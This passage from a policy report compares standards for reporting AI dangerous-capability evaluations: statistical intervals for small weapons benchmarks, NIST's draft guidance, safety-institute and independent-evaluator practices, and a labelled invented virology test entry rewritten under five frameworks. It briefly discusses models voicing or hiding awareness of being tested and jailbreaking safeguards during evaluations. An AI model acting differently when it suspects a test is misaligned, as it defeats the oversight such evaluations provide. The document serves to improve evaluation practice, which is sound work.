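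Neither is quite true of a typical weapons benchmark. Experts write the questions they can think of, often several on the same topic. In an extreme case, the 50 questions might come in ten groups of five so alike that the model nearly always gets a whole group right or wrong. The test would then provide about as much information as ten questions, and the same formula would give a range of roughly 33% to 84%. A developer that reports the range should also say whether its questions overlap.

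The calculation also assumes one attempt per question and a correct answer key. It does not account for refusals, weak prompts or any other shortfall in elicitation.

#### More runs or more questions

Suppose testers run the same 50 questions ten times. The model gets 20 right every time, eight wrong every time, and the other 22 right about half the time. Its average score is about 62%.

| Test | What the interval describes | Approximate 95% interval |
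|---|---|---|
| One run | Generalized accuracy | 48% to 74% |
| Ten runs | Benchmark accuracy | 59% to 65% |
| Ten runs | Generalized accuracy | 52% to 72% |

A developer could correctly report benchmark accuracy as "62%, with an interval from 59% to 65%", but most readers would take it as a statement about virology in general, for which the interval is more than three times as wide. Running the test a hundred times would hardly narrow the wider interval, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 50 questions. A developer that follows STREAM should therefore say which kind of interval it used.

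#### What this means for thresholds

If the developer had set its rule-out threshold at 65%, a score of 62% would fall below the threshold, but the interval would extend well above it. For the whole interval to lie below 65%, the model could answer no more than 25 of the 50 questions correctly. With a score of 62%, the test would need about 970 questions to meet the same condition. Few weapons benchmarks are that long, and Anthropic's private set had 33 questions.

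A developer can deal with this with less effort by deciding beforehand to compare the threshold with the top of the interval instead of the score. Small tests would then rule out danger only when the model scored well below the threshold, which gives the developer a reason to write more questions. None of the state laws requires this, and the EU Code's "safety margin" only implies it.

### What the mixed-effects models estimate

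Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Other fields use it routinely, but AI evaluators rarely do. The "model" here is a statistical one, which the researchers fit to the results of many AI models on many questions. It gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty. In a simple version, the difference between the two determines the chance of a right answer:

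log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance of correctly answering one with a difficulty of 2. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, so it can estimate how an AI model would do on questions outside the test.

The team applied the method to 22 models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from a plain average but had the narrowest intervals. Averaging several attempts per question gave wider intervals, and the plain average gave the widest.

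#### Difficulty

On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question-writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for models than for people, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

This finding complicates dangerous capability testing. Righetti's first question was whether a test is clearly easier than the real task, which is usually a matter of human judgment. If human ratings are a poor guide to what is hard for models, a model could fail a question that experts rate as easy and still complete a step they rate as hard.

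#### Consistency

The method also splits the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables of data and the other about judging whether a logical argument is valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently across attempts than on the logic task, but their results varied more between questions.

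Two models with the same average score can pose very different risks when an attacker can try again. Suppose both score 50%, but one always gets the same half of the questions right and the other has an even chance on every question. After five attempts at each question, the first has got 50% right at least once, and the second about 97%. The gap between Anthropic's single-attempt scores and OpenAI's scores for 12 attempts therefore depends on how consistently each model answers as well as on the number of attempts.

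#### Limits of the method

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, usually including that question difficulties follow a bell-shaped curve. A weapons benchmark with 40 routine questions and ten very hard ones would not fit that assumption well. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions, and that these checks can expose faults in a benchmark's design.

A lack of data is the greater obstacle to using the more elaborate method. The researchers had results from 22 models on public tests. A developer with a private set of 33 questions may have results from only a few of its own models, which is a weak basis for estimating each question's difficulty. For such tests, the Wilson interval and a clear statement of its assumptions are probably enough. Developers could use the more elaborate method on benchmarks that several companies share, such as the Virology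 Capabilities Test, if they published item-level results as Practice 3.2 suggests.

### Comments on the draft

NIST accepted comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. It said it did not plan to publish them, though the public might be able to obtain them. The public debate therefore consists mainly of letters that commenters released themselves.

#### The case for reporting reliability

The longest of these letters comes from researchers at Princeton University. They support the draft's structure but argue that accuracy alone is not enough to describe a model, especially one that acts as an agent. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and they divide reliability into four parts:

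- **Consistency:** whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with faults, changes in its environment and differently worded instructions
- **Predictability:** whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- **Safety:** how serious the consequences are when it does fail

Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled real technical faults well but failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

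Princeton University researchers recommend that evaluators run each task several times (the team used five runs), vary the prompts and conditions, and ask the agent how confident it is. Reports would give a score for each part of reliability, show how results varied between runs, and describe the worst failures alongside the average. The researchers also want NIST to describe the release of transcripts as a precondition for judging an agent's safety, because their own review of transcripts from a customer service test found wrong charges and refunds that the final scores did not show.

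They also found that errors in an answer key distort reliability more than accuracy. If the key marks a confident, correct answer as wrong, the agent looks overconfident. When they removed the known errors from one benchmark, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

The researchers call their findings preliminary and tested only a few benchmarks. They are also recommending their own framework, and repeating each task five times multiplies the cost. Their strongest point is that an agent that succeeds 70% of the time may be useless to businesses that want to automate work.

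Low reliability is less reassuring when the capability is dangerous, because an attacker who can recognise a right answer can keep trying until one appears. An attacker without that ability may waste months on a wrong answer, such as a faulty DNA sequence of the kind seen in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Predictability is therefore probably the most useful of the four measures for a weapons test, since a model that correctly flags its unreliable answers would help a novice more than its accuracy suggests. Developers could measure it with little extra work by asking the model for a confidence rating with each answer.

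#### The civil rights letter

The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and Common Cause, objected in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. The alliance had applied the draft to a test of whether several language models steer homebuyers by race. It concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure, and that a well-run evaluation can still miss the harms that matter most.

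The groups want Practice 1.1 to cover two kinds of discrimination in high-stakes uses such as housing, lending and employment: giving people different answers because of a protected characteristic such as race, and producing worse outcomes for a protected group. They also want evaluators to record, under Practice 1.2, whether a benchmark can detect such differences, and they want reports to break down results by protected group. Several of these requests use the word "require", but the guidance is voluntary and cannot impose requirements.

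Two of the letter's practical findings apply to any test with an autograder, although the letter does not concern weapons. If the company that supplies an autograder withdraws it, nobody can repeat the test in the same way, so the groups ask evaluators to plan for a replacement. The alliance also found that checking the raw data by hand caught invented content and faulty prompts that automated marking had missed. STREAM covers whether developers checked their autograders against people, but not what they would do if the autograder were withdrawn.

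In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the Box Commons, a lesser-known group, says it expects certifiers, regulators and insurers to rely increasingly on evaluation results, and asks NIST to allow for readers without technical training.

### No final version, and several templates

As of late November 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 or a reply to the comments. Neither is on NIST's list of news from the centre, but that list may be incomplete, since it also omits the draft's announcement. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, still linked to the January draft in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

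NIST has meanwhile moved on to other drafts, including AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments instead of using ready-made tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). NIST took comments on it until 6 October. Customised tests may suit each organisation better, but they would make it harder to compare developers' results.

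A standard form for results would help with that, and NIST is working on templates in more than one project. ISED links to an evaluation report template from the US centre and expects more evaluators to adopt such forms, but wants the forms to stay flexible because rigid ones could encourage gaming or hold back new methods. In July 2026 NIST also released a first draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). NIST calls it a "zero draft", a text that it develops with interested parties and then hands to private standards bodies.

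A separate NIST consortium has a group working on templates for documenting datasets, models and tests, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Another of its groups will share insights on chemical and biological evaluation. Together, the two groups could produce a federal counterpart to STREAM's three-page template, but NIST has announced no such plan. Any such template would be voluntary unless a regulator adopted it.

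## Guidance from safety institutes and independent evaluators, 2026

NIST wrote its drafts for anyone who runs a benchmark. During 2026, government institutes and independent evaluators that test other organisations' models also published guidance on what they should disclose about their own work. Their tests are a minority of the evidence in model reports. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them and reports that 68% were internal. But these outside tests are often the only evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities that doesn't come from its developer.

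### The network of government institutes

The government institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

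The network's members don't all give the same reasons for taking part. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government says it wants practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The UK institute writes about building trust so that people adopt AI with confidence. Governments with different aims probably find it easier to agree on how to measure a model than on what score is dangerous, and their joint documents deal almost entirely with measurement.

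A joint statement followed in February 2026, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted on its website. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, several of which concern reports. Evaluators should:

- state what they were testing for, having decided this before the test
- describe their methods, choices and reasons well enough for others to replicate the results
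- describe each evaluation separately, including its elicitation
- include estimates of uncertainty
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists

The third item addresses a fault in published reports such as OpenAI's on GPT-5, which did not link some elicitation techniques to particular tests.

Two of the statement's five open questions also concern reporting: what information evaluators should share, and how flexible report templates should be. The members agreed that templates help but did not agree on how closely evaluators should have to follow them.

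### The July best-practice document

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, the 20-page *Best Practice*. The guide is for evaluators who run automated tests that other people have built. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as support for the growing number of third-party evaluators.

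The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2 and adds detail on elicitation. Unlike the NIST document, it has no stage on reporting, so its advice on disclosure is scattered among instructions for choosing, running and debugging a test. The Network asks evaluators to "report" some facts and "document" others.

| Subject | What evaluators should set down | Report or document? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Why they ran the test and what they meant to measure | Report |
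| Reasoning effort | The setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers | Report with the results |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors, confidence intervals or similar | Report with the results |
| Evaluation awareness | Any case in which the model voiced a suspicion that it was in a test, and how this might affect validity | Report with the results |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar settings, with reasons | Document |
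| Provider | The company whose servers ran the model, and any known details of the set-up | Document |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on or off and why, with any jailbreaks tried and their effects | Document |
| Elicitation changes | What the evaluators changed, why, and what it did to the results, including settings they discarded | Document |
| Data splits | Which questions they used for tuning and which for the final score, with reasons | Document |
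| Scoring | The number of attempts at each question and how they combined the results | Document |

The difference in wording matters because an evaluator could document something without publishing it. The Network probably expects publication, since it says that records of elicitation let others judge whether a test was fair, and the February statement calls for elicitation to be described in the report itself. But an evaluator who followed the July guide literally could publish a score with its interval and reasoning effort without saying whether the model had been refusing questions.

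#### Providers and compressed models

The advice on providers covers a problem that most of the other standards barely address. Several companies may offer the same model, and some quantise it (store its numbers at lower precision so it runs more cheaply) or shorten the amount of text it can handle. An evaluator who tests an open-weight model through such a service may get a much lower score than an attacker would get with the full version.

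To catch this, the Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores. The suggested exploratory set typically contains two to five questions, which is enough to reveal a badly broken set-up but little else. A model that answers 80% of such questions correctly would get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time. Detecting a moderately weakened model would require comparing many more answers.

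#### Separate questions for tuning and for the final score

Elicitation involves trying many prompts and settings and keeping the best. If testers choose the best prompt on the questions used for the final score, they partly select for luck. Suppose they try 20 equally good prompts on a 50-question test, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with each. If the 20 scores varied independently, the highest would typically be about 63%.

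The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

- **Exploratory set:** two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- **Tuning set:** typically 70–80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings
- **Evaluation set:** typically 20–30% of the questions, which the testers do not look at until they have finished tuning

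Holding back 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score is good practice for a long benchmark, but it makes the score on a short weapons test less precise. With 50 questions, only 10 to 15 would be held back. A model that got eight out of 13 right would score about 62%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 36% to 82%. For 31 out of 50, the interval would be 48% to 74%. With Anthropic's private set of 33 questions, only seven to ten would be held back.

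The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. An evaluator with a short private test could tune the prompts on a similar public benchmark and keep all the private questions for the final score.

When testers are assessing whether a model is dangerous, an inflated score errs on the side of caution. But it still gives a developer that dislikes the finding fair grounds to object to the method, and it makes comparisons with experts or earlier models unfair. Reporting which questions the testers used for tuning would resolve both problems.

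#### When a model says it is being tested

An evaluator should report any evaluation awareness that the model voices, for example in its written reasoning. The Network warns that a model may be aware of the test without saying so, and that measuring unspoken awareness remains an open research problem. Reporting voiced awareness is therefore useful, but a report that the model voiced none is only weakly reassuring. The disclosure would be more useful if it included the number of transcripts in which the model remarked on the test. If it did so in 40 of 500 transcripts, the evaluator could compare its scores in those 40 with its scores in the rest.

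#### What the guide excludes

The guide covers only automated tests and does not explain how to interpret their results. It excludes red teaming and other safeguard tests, agent tests, expert assessments, studies of how models tend to behave, and uplift studies. Many of its practices also apply to agent tests, but the Network refers readers elsewhere for the details.

Like STREAM, the guide excludes much of the evidence that a dangerous capability assessment depends on. It also excludes interpretation, so it gives no advice on choosing a threshold or judging risk from a score. The members plan to work on agents next.

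### Canada's five elements

The Canadian AI Safety Institute took up the question of what to share in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which ISED published. The post covers all kinds of evaluation, not just automated ones, and asks every evaluator to be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, a report should contain five elements:

- **Intent.** The report should state why the evaluators ran the test and what kind of use it represents. A test of an ordinary user who asks once gives little information about a malicious one who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways.
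- **Method.** This includes how the evaluators calculated the score, the version and prompt of any autograder, the instructions to any human markers, and how far people checked automatic marks. The evaluators should also describe the questions, including their language and when somebody wrote them.
- **Model specifications.** Readers need the model's version, its temperature setting, and the prompts that it received.
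- **Limits.** Evaluators should give confidence intervals, say whether the best models' scores have become too close to tell apart, and name likely sources of error.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Evaluators should disclose their relationship with the company that built or deployed the model.

The date of the questions matters because some answers change, such as who is prime minister of Canada, the post's example. Hacking tests have a similar problem, since a software flaw that was secret when the testers wrote the task may have public write-ups a year later. The task may then be easier for a model that is no better at hacking.

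#### Comparing 83 with 87

The post gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right, with an interval from 74% to 89%, mainly to warn about comparisons between models. A model that gets 87 right looks better, but its interval runs from about 79% to 92%. Because the intervals overlap, ISED argues, there may be no statistical reason to believe that either model is better.

That is correct for these two scores. Even if the second model got every question right that the first did, plus four more, the evidence would be weak. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would favor the same model by chance one time in eight.

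Overlap is only a rough test, though. A model that got 93 would have an interval of about 86% to 97%, which also overlaps with the first model's. Yet if the two models were equally good, a ten-point gap at this level would arise by chance about three times in 100. A developer could use overlapping intervals to claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the last when the evidence suggests otherwise. Evaluators can avoid this by testing the difference directly, preferably using the results for each question.

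An interval doesn't show errors that push every result in the same direction, such as an autograder consistently misclassifying refusals as wrong answers. ISED recommends human spot checks and asks evaluators to disclose how extensive they were.

#### What counts as a conflict

ISED does not specify what a disclosure of interests should contain. An evaluator could write that it "has worked with the developer" and omit that the developer paid for the study, chose the evaluator and could end its access to future models. Staufer and colleagues found that such details are rarely public. According to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, developers funded some of the outside evaluators that helped assess their models, and the rest of the money came largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders. The study covers only relationships that evaluators and funders had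 disclosed.

### Three audiences for sensitive detail

ISED advises evaluators to decide what to withhold according to who will read it:

| Audience | What evaluators should share |
|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand and assess the result, without anything that would help an attacker |
| Trusted actors, such as governments and oversight bodies | More sensitive information, under suitable controls |
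| The developer or owner of the system | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so that they can fix them |

The Frontier Model Forum also used three groups, but it was advising developers on what to release about their own tests. In ISED's version, the evaluator decides what to release, and the developer is one of the readers. This removes one conflict of interest, because the developer no longer chooses which findings about its own model to withhold. Evaluators may still have a conflict if they want to stay on good terms with the developer. ISED doesn't discuss what an evaluator should do if its contract prevents it from sharing a finding with a government.

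ISED also wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. This creates a conflict in dangerous capability testing, because an alarming result matters more to the public but is also more hazardous to publish. ISED's answer is to describe hazardous questions without publishing them, so readers have to trust the evaluator's descriptions. ISED doesn't ask for a third party to confirm the descriptions, as STREAM does when a developer withholds something, or for the evaluator to say whether the withheld material would change the conclusion.

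#### Posts from France, Singapore and the EU

Three other members of the Network wrote posts for the same series. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) advises evaluators with little time or money to start with the decision the test will inform. As UK AISI summarises it, they should establish who will make that decision and which results would change the next step. They can begin with light tests, run more in-depth ones if those show something, and state the limitations in their report.

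Publishing the answer to the question about results would give readers much the same information as STREAM's criterion on what would have changed the verdict. It would also help readers interpret a small test. If an institute wrote that a score above 50% would have led it to commission a laboratory study, readers would know that a score of 30% had ended the inquiry without proving the model safe.

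Singapore's institute covered testing of whole AI systems, meaning a model with its software, tools and safeguards. It recommends measuring how a system reached a result as well as the result itself. This makes reports longer because readers need a description of everything around the model. ISED asks evaluators to name the risk or opportunity they are testing for, and refers them to the EU AI Office's post.

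### The AEF-1 standard

The institutes' guidance concentrates on tests, while AEF-1, a standard from a group of independent evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members were Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and the Princeton University group behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and colleagues wrote AEF-1, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the latest update of version 1 to 4 December 2025.

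*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators need at least the freedom to send the model any prompts they like, and ideally access to the model's internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how its results are presented.

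The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The endorsement matters because an evaluator could meet the EU Code's definition of independence and still have too little time or access to the model, which AEF-1 should reveal.

Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio helped write both AEF-1 and the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation that they list the right things.

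#### Who ran the models

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues argue that it assumes the evaluator has enough access to be worth assessing, and that a separate question comes first, which is who controls the computers, funding and model access the evaluator depends on. They examined three joint testing exercises by the Network and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models.

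In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Its staff were credited as co-authors. But Singapore and the UK led the main testing, and no published document records Kenya running a model. The researchers acknowledge that Kenya may still have been able to run one.

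Readers of a joint report might take ten institutes' names on the cover to mean ten separate checks of a result, when one or two institutes produced all the scores. A table showing who designed each task, ran the model and marked the answers would prevent this misunderstanding.

### SecureBio's published commitments

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before their release, has adopted AEF-1 and explains how it applies the standard in *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. It asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they plan to release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. Its public report should then contain the following:

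| Subject | What the report discloses |
|---|---|
| Access | Which versions SecureBio had for each evaluation, and for how long |
| Shortfalls | Whether access was too limited to assess anything relevant, and how this probably affected its judgment of the risk |
| Money | Whether the developer paid, and any other potential conflict of interest |
| Methods | Which tests it ran, with which software, tools and settings |
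| Results | The scores |
| Status of the tests | Which tests are private, which it shares with collaborators, and which are public |
| Redactions | Whether anything it removed materially affects the conclusions |

SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. It sends developers a draft before publication so they can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds hazardous material, which it identifies by using an existing set of biology requests that models should refuse or by consulting experts in universities, civil society and government.

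The commitments on shortfalls and redactions are the most valuable. Readers can use a stated shortfall to judge how far to discount a reassuring result. The rule on redactions addresses a question that ISED leaves open, although the evaluator vouches for its own omissions without outside confirmation.

#### What SecureBio adds to AEF-1

Most of SecureBio's additions protect its tests from developers who might train on them. It keeps some tasks to itself and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. A model that scores 70% on the shared tasks but 45% on equally difficult hidden ones has probably learned from the shared ones. Companies may not train on any part of the tests, and SecureBio does not give them the answers to its private tests. The principles don't commit SecureBio to publishing both scores, which would let outsiders see any gap.

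SecureBio also reports only overall statistics, so that developers can't work out which tasks to improve on. This is reasonable for a private weapons test, but it rules out the question-by-question results that NIST's draft suggests publishing. A government institute could see those results instead and say whether the average hid dangerously high scores on some tasks.

SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't present a finding out of context, and issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind. It reported independently in this way on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and has since assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before that model's release.

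#### What a reader can verify

Readers can easily check some of these commitments by looking at whether a published report lists the versions tested, the access period and who paid. They can also compare the access period with the developer's account, such as OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute about how long outside evaluators had access.

Readers can't check other commitments from the report alone. They can't tell whether a developer pressed for softer wording, trained on the shared tasks, or redacted text to protect its reputation rather than business secrets. A government institute that read the unredacted draft could answer the question about redactions.

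The larger gap is that SecureBio promises its own report only where public disclosure is appropriate, and otherwise speaks of publishing when this is "necessary and helpful". If it assesses a model and publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether the findings were hazardous, the developer's own summary was fair, or the model was never released. Publishing a list of every completed assessment, with its date and a one-line reason wherever there is no report, would distinguish these cases without revealing results.

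## One test result reported under each standard

In the invented entry at the start, a developer reported that its model scored 62% on a 50-question virology troubleshooting test and concluded that the model did not reach the developer's high-risk threshold. This section assumes that the entry is true and that the developer rewrites it to satisfy five documents in turn: STREAM, the EU Code, NIST AI 800-2, the Canadian institute's minimum and California's SB 53. The facts the developer adds are also invented.

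### The STREAM version

The test is multiple choice and has a human baseline, so 20 of the 28 criteria apply. The public would see everything in the table except details the developer redacts.

| Criteria | What the developer would add |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance, 1(i)–(iii) | "We are concerned about a small group with undergraduate science training that tries to make a known virus and needs help when experiments fail. Answering these questions is easier than giving that help, so a score below 75%, the experts' average, is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. We set this threshold before testing. Here is a typical question and answer, with the virus blacked out." |
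| Construction and scoring, 2(i)–(iii) | "The model answered all 50 questions. Each has five options and one right answer. Two of our virologists wrote the answer key, and two from a university checked it. We dropped three draft questions on which they disagreed." |
| Version and safeguards, 3(i)–(ii) | "The score of 62% comes from a copy of the model that we trained not to refuse, and it answered every question. The released model, with refusal training and a filter, refused 43 questions and scored 10%. We did not try to bypass its safeguards, because the copy shows what it could do without them." |
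| Elicitation, 3(iii) | "We asked the copy to reason before answering, and give the prompt below. It had one attempt per question, no tools or supporting software, a limit of 6,000 words and a temperature of 1. We describe the data we used to stop it refusing." |
| Performance, 4(i)–(iii) | "It got 31 questions right in one run, or 62% (95% interval 48–74%). With web search, and taking the most common of five answers, it scored 70% (56–81%). This is the highest score we obtained under any condition. We searched the training data for the questions and found none." |
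| Baseline, 5(i-a)–(i-c) | "Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 75% (69–81%). We recruited them through a professional society and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for high scores. They had four hours and typically used three. They could search the web but not use AI." |
| Interpretation, 6(i)–(v) | "We rate the model below high risk and released it with our standard safeguards. This test counted most, followed by expert red teaming. A score of 75% under any condition would have raised the rating, and we registered this with a government institute. Better tools may add five points within six months, which would take the model to the threshold. Our next model will probably cross it. The safety team had nine days to consider the results. One of its six members wanted a high-risk rating, and we agreed to retest in three months." |

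The original entry was accurate, but the additions make its conclusion look much weaker. With web search, the model scored within five points of the threshold, and the interval for that score includes the threshold. That score is also the fairer one to compare with the experts' results, since they could search the web. Readers could object that 75% is a lenient threshold, because a model slightly worse than a virologist might still be very useful to a novice. A developer can choose a poor threshold under STREAM, but readers can see that it is poor.

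The sentence about the 70% score costs almost nothing and does the most to change a reader's mind.

McCaslin and colleagues allow one exception to the threshold criterion, giving full credit without a threshold if the developer states that the test is not central to its risk assessment. A developer could use this exception to play down a test with an awkward result, but it would still have to say, under criterion 6(i), which evidence its conclusion rested on.

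### The EU Code version

The developer could not satisfy the Code just by rewriting the entry, because the Code also covers how the testing is done. The main run gave the model no tools, although anyone in the group the developer is worried about could use web search. Under Appendix 3.2, the 70% score would probably become the main result. Samwald and colleagues also call for open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected abilities, and for outside evaluators unless an exemption applies.

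The Model Report would cover the version, scoring, elicitation and baseline much as the STREAM entry does. The developer would then add the following, all of which goes to the AI Office:

- **Reasons for release (Measure 7.2).** The developer explains why a score of 70% is acceptable when the threshold is 75%, how large its safety margin is, and what would undermine the argument. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, so five points may be hard to defend.
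- **Estimates of risk (Measure 7.3(1)(d)).** It estimates the probability and severity of harm, for example "unlikely" and "very severe", and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.
- **Samples (Measure 7.3(1)(f)).** It sends at least five of the 50 questions, chosen at random, with the model's answers and nothing blacked out.
- **The rest of the filing (Measures 7.3 and 7.4).** It adds its accounts of testing resources, safeguards, security and future plans, with any reports that outside evaluators allow it to share.

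The public might see only this:

> We assessed the risk that the model could help someone carry out a biological attack and found it acceptable. Safeguards include refusal training and a filter on the model's answers.

That would probably meet Measure 10.2, although it gives less detail about the test than the original entry. The Code doesn't explicitly require an interval either, so the AI Office could receive the 70% score without learning that the plausible range is 56% to 81%.

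### The NIST AI 800-2 version

Under NIST's draft, the developer would describe the purpose of the test, record its settings and limit its conclusion to what the test can support:

> We use this test as a proxy for the help a novice would need in a laboratory. With one attempt per question and no tools, the model answered 62% of the 50 questions correctly. Its accuracy on similar questions is probably between 48% and 74%. The result does not show how well the model would do with tools or how much it would help someone working in a laboratory.

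The developer would also consider publishing the result for each question, with the questions identified by harmless labels, and transcripts that reveal nothing dangerous. The guidance is voluntary, so the public would see only what the developer chose to release.

A developer following Practice 3.3 would limit its conclusion to this test. However, none of the draft's practices is about thresholds or expert baselines, so the developer could follow them all without reporting that the experts averaged 75%.

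### The Canadian version

The STREAM entry already contains most of the minimum that ISED published, including the scoring, version, temperature, prompt and interval. The developer would need to add a few facts, all public:

> We meant the test to represent a malicious user with ordinary skills who asks each question once. Our staff wrote the questions in English in early 2026, ran the test and marked the answers. We sell access to the model. Our last three models scored between 58% and 64%, so the test hardly separates them.

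The final sentence covers saturation. The statement about selling access may seem obvious in a developer's own document, but it matters more when the developer has paid an outside evaluator to write the report.

ISED doesn't ask for a threshold or reasons for release, so a developer could meet its minimum without explaining the phrase "does not reach our high-risk threshold".

### The California version

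A developer large enough for SB 53's summary duties could replace the entry with this:

> We assessed the risk that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, as our safety framework requires. The model is below our high-risk threshold. No outside evaluator took part. Our safety committee reviewed the assessment before release.

The public would see all of it, along with a framework that describes in general terms how the developer sets thresholds. The original entry contains more about the test than California requires.

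The ban on misleading statements adds some protection. If the model had scored 78% with web search, claiming that it was below a 75% threshold would probably break the law. But its highest score was 70%, so the claim would be literally true even if the developer omitted the second result.

### The five compared

In the table, "required" means that an evaluator must include the item to follow the document fully, even though most of these documents are voluntary. NIST's entries are all "suggested" or "absent" because its draft offers voluntary practices. "Absent" there means that none of the nine practices is about the item. Numbers refer to STREAM's criteria, the Code's measures and appendices, and NIST's practices. Names in the Canadian column are the post's headings or topics.

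| | STREAM (public) | EU Code (AI Office) | NIST AI 800-2 (evaluator decides) | Canadian minimum (mostly public) | SB 53 (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Required, 1(i) | Required, 7.3(1)(c) | Suggested in part: the test's purpose, 1.1 | Required in part: purpose and type of user, "Intent" | Absent |
| Example question | Required, 1(iii) | Required: five samples, 7.3(1)(f) | Suggested: transcripts, 3.2 | Suggested: invented examples, "What to withhold" | Absent |
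| Model version and safeguards | Required, 3(i)–(ii) | Required, 7.1(3) and 7.3(2) | Suggested as details of the test, 3.2 | Version required, safeguards only implied, "Specifications" | Absent |
| Elicitation | Required, 3(iii) | Required, 7.3(1)(e) | Suggested, 2.1–2.4 and 3.2 | Required in part: prompts and settings, "Specifications" | Absent |
| Grading | Required, 2(ii)–(v-c) | Required, 7.3(1)(e) | Suggested, 3.2 | Required, "Methodology" | Absent |
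| Uncertainty | Required, 4(ii) | Suggested, glossary entry on internal validity | Suggested, 3.1 | Required, "Interpretation" | Absent |
| Baseline | Required, or a reason and a substitute, 5(i)–(ii) | Required "where applicable", 7.3(1)(e) | Absent | Suggested: other models' scores, "Interpretation" | Absent |
| Threshold set in advance | Threshold and its timing required; setting it first suggested, 1(ii) | Risk tiers required before release, not before testing, 1.1 and 4.1 | Absent | Absent | Required in part: general approach to thresholds, in the framework |
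| Reasons for release | Required, 6(i) | Required, 7.2 | Absent | Absent | Required in part: steps taken under the framework |
| Conflicts of interest | Required in part: employers of test designers and markers, 2(iii) and 2(iv-a) | Required in part: outside evaluators' independence, Appendix 3.5 | Absent | Required, "Potential conflicts of interest" | Absent |
| Outside check | Required only for withheld details, section 4.2 | Required, with two exemptions, Appendix 3.5 | Absent | Suggested for held-back questions, "What to withhold" | Check absent; extent of outsiders' involvement required |

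None of the five standards strictly requires a developer to set its threshold before testing the model. STREAM comes closest, because a developer that sets its threshold afterwards has to disclose this.

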